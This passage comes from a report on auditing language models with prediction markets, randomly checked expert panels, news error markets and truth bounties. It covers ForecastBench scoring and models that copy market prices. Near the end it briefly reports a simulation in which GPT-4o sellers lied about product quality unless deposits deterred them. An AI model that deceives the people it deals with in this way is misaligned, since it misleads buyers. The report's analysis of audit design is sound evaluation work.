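Researchers could spot these failures because they had the correct answers. A developer who used such a reward on claims without rulings would see only rising agreement. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that groups of some small models become confident in false claims after exchanging views, and it suggests testing pairs of models on known falsehoods before relying on a group. Developers would have to repeat this test for each new generation of models. Most of the training and market experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reviews research indicating that more capable models have more strongly correlated errors.

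## Auditing models with markets

Models that agree may share the same mistake, so an auditor needs an outside standard, which market prices could provide. An auditor can compare a model's forecasts with prices on existing platforms or open new markets on the model's claims.

### Scoring forecasts against prices

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with both markets and people. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the method. Every two weeks the institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from templates applied to data series such as inflation rates. The other half, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Entrants to the main leaderboard may use any tools. They also see a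 price for each market question, usually about ten days old when forecasts are due.

Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. On market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's Brier score. If the price was 40% and the event happened, the market's score is 0.36. A model that said 50% scores 0.25, and its adjusted score is 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11, where lower is better. A model that submits the market's current price gets an adjusted score of zero.

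The institute then adds the market's average score back and converts the result to a scale that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

(1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Cassi AI's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Tests found no significant difference in overall accuracy, with p-values from 0.14 to 0.41, but this does not show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good. The institute also warns that its human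 forecasts date from 2024.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. It also raises the possibility that the leading systems were just repackaging market prices rather than forecasting. As evidence, it cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its own explanation, had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

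Good Judgment also says that superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they were certain of a rate cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. They were right, but moving from 92% to 100% on a single event improves the Brier score by only 0.006.

The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more recent comparison from a separate contest on Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

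### The copying problem

A model can do well on market questions by repeating the price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. This put it at the top of the market rankings, ahead of newer models. An earlier version of the test rewarded copying even more, because the institute scored each market question against the crowd's forecast until the question resolved (ForecastBench, 2025).

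*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post with public code, used 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions to measure how much entrants' forecasts added beyond the market prices. Of 527 entrants with at least 50 such questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Two appeared to do better, Cassi's system and the median superforecaster, but neither result was significant after correcting for the number of tests. About 90 entrants were close enough to the market that their true advantage could have been zero, and chance alone would make about two of them look significantly better.

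Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve some credit anyway, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had named because it ranked highly on much of the same data.

The method matches the institute's description of its scoring, but the post's summary slightly misstates the result. The 442 entrants lost to the market price on the day forecasts were due, whereas the summary says they lost to the price they were shown. The due-date price reflected about ten more days of news, so some entrants may have lost only because the market had fresher information. In the post's fairer comparison, submitting the older price unchanged would have earned a Brier Index of 70.93, and 204 of the 273 entrants on the published leaderboard scored no better. Superforecasters scored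 75.6 and Cassi 76.6.

The institute also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 50 |
| Institute's models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Institute's models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price they were shown | 70.9 |

Seeing the market price improved the models' results by about 16 points, but they would have done almost 3 points better if they had given that price as their answer instead of adjusting it.

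Agreement with the price is therefore a poor test of any model that can see the price. Suppose prices are typically off by 10 percentage points, and a model that has never seen them is also off by 10 points, for unrelated reasons. Its average squared distance from the price is 0.02, while a copying model's is zero. An auditor who measured agreement would prefer the copier, although the two are equally accurate. The independent model is also more useful, because averaging its forecast with the price halves the expected squared error, while averaging in the copier's forecast changes nothing. The auditor also can't tell from the copier's score how it will answer when there is no price to copy.

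Close agreement with market prices doesn't prove that a model copied them either. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would give a probability near the price.

Comparisons over time also need care. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and had not changed. The questions entering the pool had become harder for the market, which raised the average score that the institute adds back. An auditor comparing a model's April and August indexes could mistake the effect of harder questions for a decline in the model.

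### Hiding the price

The obvious remedy is to hide the price, score the model on outcomes and compare its score with the market's. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) did this with ten models on 150 Kalshi markets. Each model forecast at five points in a market's life and could search for pages published before the forecast date. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 17% lower (better) than the market's soon after a market opened, but 83% higher just before the close. A new market may have had few informed trades, while the price just before the close reflects nearly all the news.

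An auditor would most want to look at sharp disagreements. When Claude disagreed with the market by more than 20 points, it was on the winning side 81% of the time if the price was within 10 points of 50%, but only 20% of the time if the price was above 90% or below 10%. Winning 20% of the bets at those extreme prices would still have been profitable, because betting on the unlikely side costs less than 10 cents per dollar of payout. Claude exaggerated its doubts about extreme prices, but the doubts may still have contained information.

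These figures are based on 68 and 81 forecasts, many of them about the same markets, and come without margins of error. Still, they suggest that an auditor should treat a disagreement as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the model is wrong.

Hiding the market price from a model is also becoming harder. A search that excludes later pages can still return an article that quotes the odds, and Bastani and colleagues expect capable models to look for the price without being asked.

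### Betting on what a panel would rule

Existing prices cover only the questions that bettors like. To check what a model says about medicine or contract law, an auditor would have to open new markets. Hiring experts to rule on every claim would defeat the purpose, but the auditor could have them rule on a random few, as in the decision market on whether online experiments would replicate. For 10,000 claims, it could work like this:

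1. The auditor draws the claims from the model's answers and words each one so that an expert panel could rule on it.
2. People trade contracts that pay $1 if the panel rules the claim true.
3. When trading closes, the auditor picks 200 claims (2%) at random, and the panel rules on them without seeing the prices.
4. Bets on those 200 claims pay out. The auditor cancels all other bets and returns the money.

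Someone who believes a claim is p likely to be ruled true, and buys a share at price π, now has an expected profit of

0.02 × (p − π) + 0.98 × 0.

This is positive whenever p is above π, just as if the panel ruled on everything. Traders therefore have a reason to move the price towards the same value, and a price of 90 cents still means roughly a 90% chance that the panel would call the claim true.

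But the profit is only a fiftieth of what it was, so the auditor has to raise the stakes fiftyfold to restore it. The table uses the earlier LMSR trade, in which someone who thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80.

| Arrangement | Money put up | Checked, ruled true | Checked, ruled false | Not checked | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims checked, b = $100 | $92 | +$47 | −$92 | – | $19.27 |
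| 2% checked, b = $100 | $92 | +$47 | −$92 | 0 | $0.39 |
| 2% checked, b = $5,000 | $4,581 | +$2,350 | −$4,581 | 0 | $19.27 |
| 2% checked, b = $100, winning shares pay $50, no refunds | $92 | +$6,840 | −$92 | −$92 | $19.27 |

The last row uses the payout rule from *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021), which pays winners 1 divided by the probability that a claim is selected. The paper proves that this rule gives traders the same expected profit as a market that always settles. The rule requires far less money up front than the scheme in the row above. But a trader who is right about the odds still loses the whole stake more than 98% of the time, and the auditor must be able to pay out thousands of dollars on one claim.

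Checking only 2% of claims saves money on experts but not on traders. If a ruling costs $500, the panel's bill falls from $5 million to $100,000. With b at $5,000, the auditor can lose up to $693,000 to traders on the 200 checked claims, the same maximum as when all 10,000 claims settle at b = $100. Setting b at $50 would cut the maximum loss to $6,930, but a trader would then earn only 19 cents on average from the trade in the table.

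Raising the limit on bets also doesn't help traders with little money. Take a cautious trader with $1,000, of the kind Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe, who believes a claim is 80% likely to be true when the price is fixed at 50 cents. This trader spends $600 on 1,200 shares whether all claims are checked or only 2% are, because a cancelled bet leaves them no richer or poorer. Checking only 2% cuts their expected profit from $360 to $7.20, and a higher limit wouldn't make them bet more. The design therefore suits traders with enough money to spread over thousands of claims. Refunds can at least be quick, since the auditor can draw the sample as soon as trading closes.

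### Why the checks must be random

If the auditor checked only the claims that traders doubt, a developer could keep a false claim from being checked. Suppose that, to save effort, the auditor checks every claim that closes below 50 cents and cancels the bets on the rest. A developer with a false claim trading at 40 cents could bid the price up to 51 cents. The panel would never see the claim, and the auditor would refund the developer's money.

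Chen, Kash and colleagues study this problem in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), for markets that help someone choose between actions. In an audit, the choice is which claims to check. A forecaster may profit by steering the choice, as in the earlier example of the false 20% forecast. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates their main result that such a market is strictly proper if and only if the choice is random and every option has some chance of selection. It also describes an exception for people who report at the same time without seeing each other's reports.

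Some claims can have a higher chance of being checked than others. An auditor could check 10% of the 1,000 most doubtful claims and about 1.1% of the other 9,000, again 200 in total. Payouts would then be 10 times the usual amount for the doubtful claims and 90 times for the others. According to Wang and Pfeiffer, traders don't need to know the rule, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

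Randomness is a serious drawback when the choice itself matters. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that a company using such a market must sometimes pick a plan it expects to be worse. The drawback is smaller for an auditor, who wastes only one ruling by drawing an uninteresting claim.

The incentive result applies to traders who want to make money on each trade, not to a developer with an outside reason to want high prices.

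### What the prices add to the rulings

The panel's rulings on the 200 randomly chosen claims are enough to estimate the model's overall error rate. If the panel finds 20 of those claims false, the error rate is about 10%, give or take 4 percentage points. An auditor who wants only that figure can skip the market and save up to $693,000.

Prices can make the estimate a little more precise. The auditor takes the average price of all 10,000 claims and corrects it by the average gap between price and ruling on the 200 claims that have rulings. If the prices have a Brier score of 0.05 and little overall bias, the margin of error shrinks from about 4 points to 3. Getting the same reduction from more rulings would take about 160 of them and cost $80,000.

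The better reason to run the market is to find particular errors. If ten of the 10,000 claims are dangerously false, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including any of them. If traders spot these claims, their prices fall, and the auditor can send the low-priced claims to the panel separately after the bets have settled. Low prices were a reliable sign of failure in the replication markets, but those traders had only about a hundred findings to consider in all. Nobody has shown that traders would study 10,000 claims as carefully.

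Since traders are forecasting the panel's rulings, prices can't reveal a misconception that the experts share.

### Hanson's news error markets

In *News Error Markets* (Overcoming Bias), Robin Hanson proposes a similar system for journalism, in which people would bet on whether a particular statement in a news story would be judged wrong. Someone would pay to open the market and choose how the claim would be judged. The judge might check a quotation against the recording, or check the arithmetic in a calculation. Readers would see the claim coloured according to its market price, perhaps pink above 5%, red above 25%, and green below 0.1%. For comparison, Hanson estimates that 1% to 2% of specific claims in the news are wrong.

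Most markets would be too small to pay a judge, so Hanson would fund the judging with a tax on bettors' holdings and, if that isn't enough, a gamble. Suppose the tax raises $40 and the judge charges $2,000. All the money in the market, including the tax, then goes on a gamble with a 2% chance of multiplying it by 50. If the gamble succeeds, the judge gets paid and the bettors hold fifty times as much. If it fails, they lose everything, and the market reopens at the last price. This is equivalent to a random check without refunds, with the stakes multiplied by 50. The advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance how many claims to check, since claims that attract more betting are more likely to get a ruling.

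Hanson also expects publishers to trade on their own stories, by offering to sell error contracts at just under one of the colour thresholds. An AI developer could do the same. Suppose it offers 1,000 contracts at 4.9 cents each on a claim its model has made. If they all sell, it collects $49 and owes $1,000 if the judge finds an error. Anyone who thinks an error is more than 4.9% likely can profit by buying, but until someone buys them all, the price can't pass 5% and the text stays uncoloured. If the real chance of an error is 20%, keeping the text uncoloured costs the developer about $151 on average, which may be cheap for an important claim. The offer is informative only if it is large compared with what the developer gains by looking accurate.

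### Truth bounties

A simpler approach lets speakers back their statements with money, without a market. *Truth Bounties* (Arbel and Gilbert, 2024) proposes that a speaker pledge a sum to anyone who proves a statement false to private arbitrators. Readers could see whether a statement carried a bounty and whether anyone had challenged it. The two law professors founded a nonprofit, Pledged, to put the idea into practice, according to the University of Virginia School of Law.

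*100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* (Harper and Bambauer, 2026) suggests that challenges might stay open for a year and that challengers might pay a fee of a few per cent of the bounty to discourage frivolous cases. It also describes related work by the economist Marshall Van Alstyne, in which people shared more accurate information when they were rewarded for truth and penalized for falsehood. Readers trusted backed claims more, including false ones that no one had yet challenged.

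An unclaimed bounty sets a rough upper limit on the probability that a claim is false, though it doesn't give the probability itself. Suppose a bounty is worth $10,000, the non-refundable fee is $500, and preparing a case costs $2,000. A challenge is then worthwhile for anyone who thinks they have more than a 25% chance of winning. If many qualified people have looked at the claim and nobody has challenged it, the probability that it is false is probably below 25%. An unclaimed bounty of $1,000 would be almost no evidence for the claim, because even a certain win would lose money.

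A developer's cost depends on how often the model is wrong. Bounties of $10,000 on each of 10,000 claims would tie up $100 million unless a common fund could back them all. If 2% of the claims were false and challengers found every one, the developer would pay out $2 million. The developer would therefore prefer to back only its safest claims, and users would learn little about the rest. An auditor could prevent this by choosing the claims at random.

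*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar guarantee in a simulated shop where copies of GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the quality of their goods and could lie about it. They lied when only customer ratings restrained them, but less often once they could post a deposit that they would forfeit if a buyer successfully challenged the description.

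The payoffs show why the deposit has to be large. A seller who passes off cheap goods as good ones saves the difference in production cost, and loses the deposit only if the buyer challenges. Lying therefore pays unless

deposit > cost saving / chance of a challenge.

If the chance of a challenge is 2%, the deposit must be more than fifty times the saving. Buyers in the simulation discovered the true quality after every purchase, so they knew when to challenge, but someone who asks a language model about tax law may never find out that the answer was wrong. The sellers were also told to pursue profits. A bounty on a chatbot's answers would instead put the developer's money at risk, and it would affect the model only if the developer changed the model's training in response.

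### Who would pay for accuracy

Publishers have been able to post bonds on their stories for centuries, but Hanson observes that hardly any have. He estimates that only 1% to 5% of news comes from sources that use fact-checkers, and that about a quarter of those sources' readers know it. He hopes readers will value accuracy labels as a mark of prestige even if they care little about accuracy.

Harper and Bambauer (2026) are more doubtful in *Truth Markets and Their Discontents*. They think many people use news to confirm what they already believe and to feel part of a group, so better information may find few buyers. They add that small markets don't pay insiders enough to reveal what they know. For example, a congressional aide who could expose a bribe won't risk their job for $10,000. Many readers would also distrust whoever made the rulings.

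This objection is serious for coloured text in a chatbot, since users who enjoy agreement may not want to see their favourite answers turn red. It is weaker for an audit that an institution commissions. A hospital or law firm choosing between models can lose far more from a wrong answer than the audit costs, and a regulator could require an audit even if users didn't ask for it. However, an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy.

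### When the developer can trade

The designs differ most in which claims they reach and in how a developer could influence the result.

| Design | Main cost | Time to a verdict | Claims covered | Who rules | How a developer could interfere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing market prices | Little, since bettors already trade | Days to years | Public events that bettors follow | The platform | Move the price in a small market |
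| Panel with random checks | Subsidy for traders, plus rulings | Probably weeks | Anything the panel can judge | Experts the auditor appoints | Buy up its model's claims |
| News error markets | Fee to open each market, tax on bets | Set by the judging date | Statements that someone sponsors | Competing judging organisations | Hold the price below a threshold |
| Truth bounties | Pledged money and arbitration | Up to a year or more | Statements the speaker backs | Private arbitrators | Back only safe claims |

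Even ForecastBench could be manipulated. If a market's price is correct and someone pushes it off by 13 points on the day forecasts are due, the market's expected Brier score worsens by 0.017. Every entrant's adjusted score on that question then improves by 0.017, about as much as the superforecasters' whole advantage over the market. The push wouldn't help one model against another on the same question, but it would help current models against the human forecasts of 2024. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, though Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment showed how little it takes to move small Manifold markets.

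In the earlier example, a manipulator paid $22.30 to push a price from 50 to 80 cents. Doing the same in markets on 10,000 of a model's own claims would cost $223,000 with stakes at full strength, or $4,460 without the fiftyfold increase. Raising the stakes therefore also makes manipulation more expensive, but a large developer could still easily afford it.

The auditor could ban the developer and its staff from trading, but would have to verify every trader's identity, and the ban would also exclude the people who know the model's weaknesses best. It would be safer to base the published error rate only on the panel's rulings on randomly chosen claims, and to use prices to decide what else to examine. The developer's spending on its own claims would then not affect the sample or the rulings, as long as the panel never saw the prices. The developer could still hide a particular false claim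 from the price-based checks by keeping its price high, and then only the random checks might find it.
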